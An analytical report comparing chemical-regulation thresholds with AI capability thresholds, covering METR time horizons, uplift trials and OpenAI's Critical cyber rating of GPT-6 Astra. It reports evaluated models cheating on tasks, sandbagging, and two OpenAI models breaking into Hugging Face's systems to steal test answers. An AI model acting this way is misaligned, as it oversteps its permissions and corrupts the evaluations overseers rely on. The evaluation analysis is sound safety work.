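Storing less of a chemical limits how much can escape at once. Halving a stock improves safety, but cutting it from 20,100 to 19,900 pounds changes little except the legal duties. Smaller tanks need refilling more often, though, and each refill adds a truck trip and a chance of a leak while workers connect and disconnect hoses. Whether the overall risk falls depends on how much smaller the stock becomes and how far the trucks travel.

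Sites that drop below a limit can leave the federal programme by filing a deregistration form. In February 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to loosen many of the programme's requirements, and the proposal also addresses the information this form collects. If operators had to report on it what they changed before leaving, and by how much, researchers could distinguish a plant that halved its stock from one that removed a few barrels.

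The European Union's equivalent law, the Seveso III Directive, sets two quantity limits for each substance or hazard category. Sites above the lower limit must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. Those above the upper limit must also write a detailed safety report and emergency plans. In a study of the previous version of the law, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that about half of the covered sites fell between the two limits. That share does not show that firms deliberately stay below the upper limit, because many sites keep small stocks for ordinary commercial reasons.

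Without further rules, a site could hold many dangerous substances, each just under its own limit, and have no duties. Seveso III prevents this with an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit and adds the results:

q₁ ÷ Q₁ + q₂ ÷ Q₂ + …

Here q is the quantity of a chemical on site and Q is its limit. The law covers a site if its q/Q ratios add up to 1 or more. The lower limits are 50 tonnes for pure ammonia and 10 tonnes for chlorine. A site with 30 tonnes of ammonia and 6 tonnes of chlorine has 60% of each limit, so its total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the law covers it.

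The rule makes sense because one fire or explosion could release both gases, but it has gaps. Operators calculate separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards, so the law doesn't cover a site at 0.6 for toxic gases and 0.6 for flammable liquids, even though burning liquid could rupture a gas tank. The calculation also covers only one site at a time. Splitting stock between two distant sites makes the worst possible accident smaller, but may double the number of places where an accident can happen.

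Some manufacturers complain that adding up quantities makes the rule too strict. FEA, the European aerosol industry's association, argues in *Seveso III Directive* that a tonne of flammable gas in cans of a litre or less is less dangerous than a tonne in a bulk tank, yet the rule treats them the same. The industry has an interest in higher limits, but the point is reasonable, since thousands of cans are unlikely to release their contents all at once. The law counts quantity because inspectors can check it easily, but it is only a rough guide to how bad an accident could be. FEA has stopped campaigning for a higher aerosol limit because of the political climate.

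### Looking for bunching in the data

A single case rarely shows why a firm is below a legal threshold, but data on many firms can show a pattern. If the threshold had no effect, the number of plants would change smoothly as size increased past it. When firms shrink to avoid duties, there are unusually many plants just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

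The clearest evidence comes from US air-pollution permits. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) compiles permit records from 46,348 facilities in nine states. Each permit states how much pollution a plant could emit in a year, given its design, control equipment and any limits on operating hours. In most areas, a plant that could emit 100 tons or more is a "major source" and faces tighter standards, more frequent permit renewals and stricter enforcement.

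Ozaltun and colleagues found substantial bunching below the line. They also fitted a model in which plants choose their size after weighing the extra costs of being a major source. In the model, a plant slightly above 100 tons does better by shrinking to the line, and staying above it is worthwhile only for plants with potential emissions of at least about 124 tons. These findings are strong evidence that plants respond to the line, but they come from presentation slides on unfinished work, and nearly half of the records are from Illinois, so the exact figures may change.

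The effect on pollution is less certain, because the permits record potential emissions. Plants near the line actually emitted only about a fifth of what their permits allowed. A plant could get below 100 tons by installing a filter, which reduces pollution, or by accepting a limit on night-time operation when it never runs at night, which doesn't, and either would add to the bunching. The slides list Seveso among similar laws that start at a certain size, but the data do not show whether chemical stores bunch below its limits. AI laws that set a threshold in computing power create the same kind of line.

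In the Toxics Release Inventory, a reporting limit can distort the public record even if no firm tries to stay below it. *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2018) describes how the limit fell from 75,000 pounds of a chemical per year to 50,000 and then 25,000 in the inventory's first three years. A factory that processes 25,100 pounds one year and 24,900 the next can stop reporting, and its pollution then appears to fall to zero. *What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) uses Massachusetts records to study how such limits affect the conclusions that researchers, regulators and the public draw from pollution registers.

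Sites also estimate many of their own figures, and nobody regularly checks them against true releases. Moulton and colleagues cite a comparison in which the drops in pollution that sites reported often differed from those measured by nearby air monitors. EPA responded to the problem of limits mainly by lowering them for the most worrying substances, to 100 pounds for lead, 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for some dioxins. A firm can still stay just under a very low limit, but a factory that handles lead in bulk can't easily get below 100 pounds.

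The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, sets thresholds at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). According to EcoMundo's *Understanding the REACH regulation n°1907/2006 on chemical substances*, companies must submit more safety data in each higher band, and a chemical safety report from 10 tonnes. Long animal studies are mostly required from 100 tonnes and can be expensive, so a company selling 105 tonnes has a reason to sell 99 instead.

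It is plausible that companies keep their volumes just below the REACH thresholds, but there are no published data to test this. ECHA's *Registration Statistics* list 1,968 substances with a total volume of up to 10 tonnes, 1,187 between 10 and 100 tonnes, and 1,699 between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. These are totals for all companies that register a substance, while the duties depend on each company's own volume, so the dip in the middle band does not show that companies avoid the 10-tonne threshold.

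REACH bases the band on each company's own volume, which also weakens the link between the band and the risk. If ten companies each sold 99 tonnes of the same substance, they would together put 990 tonnes on the market, but none would have to provide the studies required at 100 tonnes. REACH has no equivalent of Seveso's addition rule to combine their volumes.

### Replacing a chemical with a close relative

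If a law names a substance, a manufacturer can switch to one that the law does not name. Bisphenol A (BPA), which mimics the hormone oestrogen, used to be a common ingredient of the heat-sensitive paper in till receipts. The European Union classifies it as presumed to harm human fertility and, since January 2020, has banned it from such paper at concentrations of 0.02% or more.

Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), a structurally similar chemical that does the same job and became the main replacement for BPA in receipts. According to ECHA's industry surveys, the use of BPS paper roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019, as the ban approached. BPS had no equivalent classification at the time, but it had also been studied far less. Further research found that it too interferes with hormones, and since late 2023 the Union has classified it in the same category for reproductive harm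 as BPA.

Whether the risk fell is less clear. In laboratory tests, BPS passes through skin more slowly than BPA, which should help cashiers who handle receipts all day. In piglets, however, far more of a swallowed dose of BPS than of BPA reached the blood in active form. The switch may have reduced the risk from touching receipts while increasing the risk from food and drink. Nobody knew this when the paper makers chose BPS. The switch to escape the ban is well documented, but that doesn't show that the companies knew BPS was harmful.

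Long-chain fluorinated chemicals are a more encouraging case. Manufacturers used two of them, PFOA and PFOS, to make non-stick and stain-resistant products. Both have eight carbon atoms and stay in the human body for years. American manufacturers began to phase them out around 2000, often replacing them with similar chemicals that have shorter carbon chains. Average PFOS levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% over the next two decades. The body clears some of the replacements within weeks, so the switch reduced at least one part of the exposure.

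But the shorter chemicals also last almost indefinitely in the environment. They travel more easily in water, and the carbon filters used by many waterworks remove them less well. If factories keep releasing them, concentrations in drinking water can rise, and people will take in new doses as fast as their bodies remove old ones. In 2023, the European Union added hazard classes for substances that are persistent and mobile, properties that its earlier classes did not cover.

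Regulators can prevent this kind of replacement by restricting a whole group of chemicals at once. Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS from receipt paper in 2020, so paper makers could not switch from one to the other there, as they had in the European Union. The Union's 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols once it has classified them as sufficiently hazardous. This rule is weaker because a new bisphenol stays legal until somebody has tested and classified it.

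Broad restrictions take longer to agree. Germany proposed a restriction on several bisphenols in 2022 and withdrew it for revision the following year. In January 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 fluorinated chemicals together, and ECHA's committees were still reviewing the proposal three years later. The proposal rests mainly on persistence, which the group largely shares, but manufacturers object, correctly, that the chemicals differ greatly in toxicity. A group restriction is easier to justify if its members share the property that causes concern. If that property is toxicity and it varies widely within the group, the restriction will also remove some fairly safe chemicals.

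### Grades that depend on a firm's own evidence

Suppliers can also get a milder grade without changing the product. In the European Union, each supplier normally classifies its own substances under the EU's version of the GHS and reports the results to ECHA, which publishes them in an inventory. Suppliers of the same substance often report different categories.

Suppliers may classify the same chemical differently for innocent reasons. One supplier's product may contain a toxic impurity, or one company may have a study that another has not seen. Karmaus and colleagues found that repeat acute toxicity studies in rats often place the same chemical in neighbouring categories. Some suppliers also make mistakes. The inventory shows that suppliers disagree, but not that any of them chose a mild category to win customers. Identical products are equally hazardous, however, even if one has a milder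 label.

Evidence of bias is stronger in a related field, the cleanup of toxic spills. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a spill must hire a licensed contractor to score how serious it is, and high scores bring government oversight. In *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, Marion and West (2023) found many scores bunched just below the thresholds for oversight and concluded that contractors favour the clients who pay them. A biased score lowers the spill's grade without reducing the hazard.

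Missing studies have a similar effect, because a substance that nobody has tested for a type of harm usually has no label for it. *REACH Compliance*, a report for Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), screened 1,932 registration files for substances made in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes a year and concluded that the data needed improvement. Some companies had submitted results for a different substance or reasons for not doing a test, and the screeners left these cases for closer analysis. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) extended the screening to substances made in quantities of 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year and examined eight kinds of data, including reproductive toxicity and how quickly substances break down.

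Schober's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* cites ECHA's finding that important information was missing from about 75% of the files it evaluated in 2018, while the German authorities judged 24% non-compliant. ECHA tends to choose files in which it already suspects a gap, so the 75% does not represent all registrations. Both figures show that many files were incomplete, but neither measures how many companies left data out on purpose. Using results from a similar chemical instead of running new tests can be sound science, and it spares animals. But if the two chemicals differ in the effect that matters, it lowers the grade without lowering the hazard.

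In 2020, the European Union raised the minimum share of files that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. More checks make gaps in a file riskier for companies, but each missing study can still take years to obtain, and the substance usually stays on sale in the meantime.

A complete study can also mislead if the animals are insensitive to the effect. In 2005, the biologists Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed animal studies of low-dose BPA. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. They argued that some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen. Such a rat could show no effect from BPA even if the chemical harms more sensitive animals or people.

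Industry scientists replied that their studies were larger and followed standard methods, and that these rats do react to strong oestrogens at high enough doses. The striking difference in results does not prove that anyone chose the strain to hide an effect. Laboratories often keep using a strain because they have years of data on it. The practical remedy is a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect. If the rats don't react to a suitably low dose of a known oestrogen, the regulator can learn very little from their failure to react to BPA. AI testers who make little effort to elicit a capability can get a similarly uninformative result.

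The European Union can stop suppliers from choosing among grades by adopting a harmonised classification. A national authority or a company submits a proposal, a committee of scientists at ECHA reviews the evidence, and the European Commission makes the result binding on every supplier. The Union has more than 4,000 of these classifications. Each one ends disagreement between suppliers over the hazards it covers, but most substances on the market don't have one, and the process takes years.

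Public experts can also get a classification wrong. In 2020, the EU classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The decision relied heavily on a study in which rats developed tumours after breathing large amounts of dust. Manufacturers argued that the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs and that the EU's expert committee had miscalculated the overload. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2025. A firm that disputes a strict grade is therefore not always gaming the threshold.

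The European Union revised its chemical classification law in 2024. A supplier that reports a milder category than the strictest one in the inventory must now give a reason. This leaves room for genuine differences, such as an impurity in one product, but makes unexplained ones easier to spot. Authorities should also propose classifications for groups of similar substances where the science allows, which could stop a manufacturer from escaping a classification by switching to a closely related substance. The revision came into force in December 2024 with staged deadlines, some of which the Union has since postponed, so it is too early to measure its effect. Authorities will still depend largely on studies that manufacturers commission.

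## Success curves and uplift trials: measuring AI capability like a dose-response

An AI company that sets a capability threshold needs a way to measure capability. Its testers can give a model increasingly long tasks and plot how often it succeeds. They can also give the model to one group of people but not another and compare the results. Toxicologists have long used similar methods, and some of the problems they face also arise with AI.

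### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

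*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, its length is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

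Testers then connect the model to a set of tools and let it attempt each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them if necessary.

Finally, the testers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

share solved = σ(slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A computer finds the horizon and the slope that fit the data best. When the task length equals the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the share is 50%.

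This is nearly the probit model that toxicologists use for the LD50. It uses the logistic function instead of the normal distribution, and its ratio is inverted because success falls as tasks get longer, while deaths rise with the dose. Like the LD50, the time horizon is a median on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out the slope of the curve.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with the seven months Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

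### How firm is the 27-hour figure?

Toxicologists get poor estimates of an LD50 when all their doses are on one side of it. METR has had the same trouble, because models improved faster than it could add long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. METR acknowledged in its January 2026 update on the task suite that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

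The November suite contains much longer tasks, which should help. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human completion times for these tasks are mostly estimates, so METR has partly exchanged one source of error for another.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all too high or too low by the typical difference between two people. An error that affects every task equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it cancels out when models are compared. Trevan relied on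 the same principle when he tested each drug batch alongside a standard sample. The error would not cancel if METR had given its harder tasks to its better workers, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it had.

Two other biases affect the human times in opposite directions. METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. METR's workers are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone already familiar with the project would.

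Human working time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A doubling of a model's horizon therefore does not always represent the same amount of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

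METR also finds it increasingly hard to measure work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, but staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a year after every model had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a useful curve to them.

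### Two models with the same horizon

Suppose models A and B both have a 27-hour horizon, but A's curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and B's has a slope of 1.2. On a logistic curve, the success rate is 80% where slope × log₂(27 ÷ length) equals 1.39. For A, this is 2.3 doublings below the horizon, or about 5.4 hours. For B, it is 1.15 doublings below, or about 12 hours.

| Task length | Model A (slope 0.6) | Model B (slope 1.2) |
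|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 99.7% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 108 hours | 23% | 8% |
| 216 hours | 14% | 3% |

A's slope is realistic. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) discusses results in which the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 0.7.

The left side of the curve matters for reliable work. A firm that wants to leave a model unsupervised may need it to succeed 99% of the time. Model A reaches that level only on tasks of up to 8 minutes, while model B reaches it on tasks of up to 1.9 hours. The firm would much prefer B, although the two models have the same horizon.

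For misuse, the right side of the curve can matter more, because a criminal who can try again needs only one success. On a 216-hour task, ten independent attempts would give at least one success 78% of the time with A and 24% with B. A, the model with the shallower curve, is therefore more dangerous when misused, even though it is worse for ordinary work.

If each attempt costs $100, a success costs on average $100 divided by the chance of success, or about $700 with A and $3,800 with B. A well-funded attacker could afford either, and would care less about the slope than about whether the chance of success is above zero.

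The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which isn't true of real attempts. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, one attempt per task would solve half of all the tasks. If every task had that same 50% chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time, but with GPT-5's pattern, ten attempts per task would solve only about 67% of the tasks.

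However, "failed every time" describes only a handful of runs. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail all six of METR's attempts about half the time, but an attacker who used it to make 50 attempts at the same task would almost certainly succeed. Six runs are enough to find the middle of the curve but too few to measure rare successes reliably. The other end of the curve is hard to measure too. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

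The shape of the curve doesn't show how much retrying helps. Ord suggested in 2025 that a model fails at a constant rate per minute of human working time, so its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than that on long tasks, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) contains an objection. If some tasks suit a model and others don't, the long tasks it completes will mostly be the suitable ones. The average failure rate would then appear to fall even if the rate on each task were constant. Trevan had a similar worry about mice, since mixing sensitive and hardy animals can produce a misleading curve. AI testers can check for this by running the same task a hundred times, whereas toxicologists can't retest a mouse that has died. For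 dangerous capabilities, the repeated runs seem well worth the expense.

### Computing budget as a dose

Task length takes the place of dose in the time-horizon formula, but it measures how hard the task is. Computing budget is more like a dose, because a tester can hold the task constant, let the model use more tokens and see whether it succeeds more often.

METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) lists ways to summarise such a curve. A tester can fix the budget and report the score, which resembles the GHS skin irritation test, which fixes the dose and measures the effect. Or the tester can fix the score and report the budget needed to reach it, as the LD50 does with dose. Kwa and colleagues instead gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off. This is sensible if the curve plateaus, but some curves keep rising for as long as testers are willing to pay.

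The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such a rise in its cybersecurity tests, where each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model solved 10% of tasks with a million tokens and gained 6 points per doubling, it would solve 46% with 64 million. A dose-response curve is also nearly straight around its middle when the dose is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The success rate must eventually level off, because it can't exceed 100%. AISI cautions that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the tools around it.

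How the tester allocates the budget also matters. AISI distinguishes between one long run, which lets the model work through a problem at length, and several parallel runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Toxicologists similarly distinguish between a single large dose and repeated small ones.

Parallel runs help most when success is easy to recognise. METR's catalogue cites AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. It also cites a study in which the gains from repeated sampling stopped after several hundred attempts if no automatic check could pick out the right answer. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so a model can keep trying, at least until the defenders notice. Someone growing a pathogen, by contrast, may wait weeks for an unclear result,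 and each attempt uses up materials. A given success rate per attempt is therefore more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, although a success in biology could do far more harm.

A budget limit can also hide how capable a model is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its cyber suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the success rates would have been too high to calculate a time horizon. Similarly, a toxicologist whose smallest dose kills every animal learns only that the LD50 is below that dose. The toxicologist can then test smaller doses, just as evaluators can lower the token budget to make models easier to compare, but an attacker doesn't have to observe that budget.

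The Decoder reported from the institute's work that the apparent speed of progress depends partly on the budget testers choose. Newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks, so a better overall score does not mean that a model is better at everything. The Decoder also noted that falling token prices could let more people afford large token budgets. A model that posed no danger to other people's networks at $100 per attempt could then become dangerous at the same price two years later, even with the same weights. A company could account for this by publishing success rates at several budgets and repeating its risk assessment when prices fall.

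### Trials of novices with and without AI

Success curves describe what a model does by itself, but in biology companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model helps a person to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists six companies' definitions. Under most of them, a model crosses the threshold if it gives people with little expertise "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help towards a biological weapon, but none of those words has an agreed numerical meaning.

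A test of a model's knowledge can't show how much the model would help a novice carry out an experiment. In AISI's tests, models long ago overtook people with doctorates, who answered 38% of the biology questions and 48% of the chemistry questions correctly. But carrying out an experiment takes more than knowing the answers, and a novice may not ask the right question or may misunderstand the reply. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

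*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together represent a virology workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

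That result is easy to overinterpret because the percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from a 9-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a 6-point increase, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling that rate. Cell culture, one of the three tasks, gave a more informative result because more people completed it: 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but people with AI also needed less time and fewer attempts. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

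Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers attribute this to some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, being easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If they are right, which is plausible, the result could change as models get better at working with video.

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% with ordinary internet access to over 17% with AI, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure is that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that interval is for a ratio of odds. The gains varied greatly between tasks. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778 with AI. On a set of long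 written questions about virology, it was 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

The two studies are compatible. AI helped people a good deal with problems they could solve on a screen, but its effect on their laboratory work was too small or too variable for a trial of 153 people to measure well. The laboratory trial is more relevant to weapons that require bench work, although its estimate is less precise.

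### Correcting for what people could do anyway

Toxicologists dealt with a similar control-group problem a century ago. When they test an insecticide, some insects die that would have died anyway. In 1925, the entomologist W. S. Abbott published a correction for this:

corrected effect = (P − C) ÷ (1 − C),

where P is the share that dies with the insecticide and C is the share that dies without it. If 20% of untreated insects and 60% of treated ones die, subtraction gives 40 points. But the insecticide could only kill the 80% that would otherwise have lived, and it killed half of them, so the corrected effect is 40 ÷ 80 = 50%.

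In an uplift trial, P is the success rate with AI and C is the rate without it. The formula then gives the share of would-be failures that AI turned into successes. The table applies it to the two studies.

| Task | Without AI (C) | With AI (P) | P ÷ C | P − C | Abbott's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks overall | 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 points | 13% |
| One coding task (average score) | 17% | 78% | 4.7 | 61 points | 73% |
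| Written virology questions (average score) | 58% | 53% | 0.9 | −5 points | −11% |
| Laboratory workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1 point | −1% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.2 | 14 points | 30% |

The choice of measure changes the ranking. The computer tasks overall show far more uplift than cell culture by the ratio P ÷ C, but cell culture shows more than twice as much by Abbott's formula. A ratio looks impressive when hardly anyone succeeds without help, since going from 1% to 4% is a fourfold gain even though 96% of people still fail. A company that promises to act on "significant" uplift could choose whichever measure suits it, so it should name the measure before the trial.

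Abbott's formula assumes that the treatment never saves an insect that would have died. AI can break the equivalent assumption by misleading someone who would have succeeded alone. The formula then gives only the net effect, which can be negative, as in two rows of the table, though neither of those differences is statistically reliable. The formula also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in P and C, and it magnifies that uncertainty when C is close to 100%.

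Choosing C is partly a policy decision. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while other companies use those of 2023 or those available now. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with a new model, 15% with the AI tools already on the market and 5% with the tools of 2021. Abbott's formula gives an uplift of 16% over the tools of 2021 and 6% over today's. The smaller figure is the better guide to how much harm a company would add by releasing this model. But if every company used a current baseline, each new model could add a little danger, and no company would ever reach its threshold even as the total grew. The Frontier Model Forum recognises this problem but also considers a fixed year too rigid in the long run. A trial would need only one extra control group to report both figures.

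### Where the comparison with toxicology breaks down

Trevan took his mice from one stock, so the share that died in a large group was a fair estimate for the whole stock. AI testers have no comparable stock of tasks. METR picks self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software, and 50% success on them doesn't mean 50% success on software work in general. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the mix of tasks as a major source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. That margin covers only the selection of tasks of this kind, not the difference between these tasks and ordinary work.

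That difference can be large. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with internal data from two AI companies. He calculated 80% horizons on real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas METR's trend would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but like METR's finding about software changes, they suggest that test results overstate performance on real work. For misuse, the error could go in either direction. Breaking into a network has a clear goal that a model can check, like METR's tasks, while organising an attack in the physical world is much messier.

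An AI model's measured ability also depends on the quality of elicitation, which has no close equivalent in a rat study. METR tries different tools on a small practice set of tasks and fixes obvious faults before it runs the main test, but it can only use the tools and prompting methods available at the time. After release, thousands of users look for better ones, and the model's measured ability can rise even though its weights stay the same. Users can also do worse than testers. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so those novices were not getting the most out of the models. Better training for the novices might have raised the measured uplift considerably.

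A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses this risk among others.

A success in a test is better evidence than a failure, because one clean success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may come from a small budget, poor tools or an unskilled user. AI testers could borrow the toxicologists' positive control by first running the whole set-up with a model known to solve similar tasks. If that model fails, the set-up is probably at fault.

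Results about AI also go out of date much faster. Sodium cyanide is as poisonous to rats now as it was in 1927. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. By December 2026, METR's time horizons had doubled about four times since the trial ended, so the trial, though good evidence about the models of mid-2025, is weak evidence about those a novice can use today.

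## OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

A company grades a model by using test results to decide whether the model has crossed a written threshold. It must then decide which safeguards the grade requires. OpenAI published much of this process in August and September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability Critical, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework.

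### Where severity, capability and exposure enter

Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025. Under it, OpenAI first decides which dangerous abilities to track. An ability must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a believable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can measure abilities closely tied to that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
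- **Net new:** the same kind of attacker could not have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a workable way to put it right.

Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. An area qualifies only if the potential harm is severe, but OpenAI does not grade severity beyond that. Nuclear weapons could easily cause harm this severe, but OpenAI researches that danger without grading it, partly because studying it fully requires classified information. A danger can therefore go ungraded because OpenAI can't measure it, rather than because it is small.

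The grade depends on a model's capability. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

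OpenAI considers exposure when it judges the safeguards. It looks at who could get the model, whether the model would refuse them, and whether monitoring would catch misuse in time. It also considers what other companies' models already make possible. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

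| Decision | Question | Component |
|---|---|---|
| What to track | Could this ability lead to severe harm? | Severity, as a yes or no |
| Which grade to give | Has the model reached High or Critical? | Hazard, measured as capability |
| Whether to release | Do the safeguards make severe harm unlikely enough? | Exposure, and through it risk |

OpenAI grades a model separately in each area, much as a chemical is graded separately in each GHS hazard class. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI research. A grade does not mean the same severity in every area. OpenAI says a Critical ability in biology could lead to millions of deaths, but it gives no comparable figure for cybersecurity.

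### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

In July 2026, two OpenAI models being evaluated broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model at the time, and the other was unreleased. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. After the break-in, the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

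OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and introduced monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

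On 18 August, many of these activities and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

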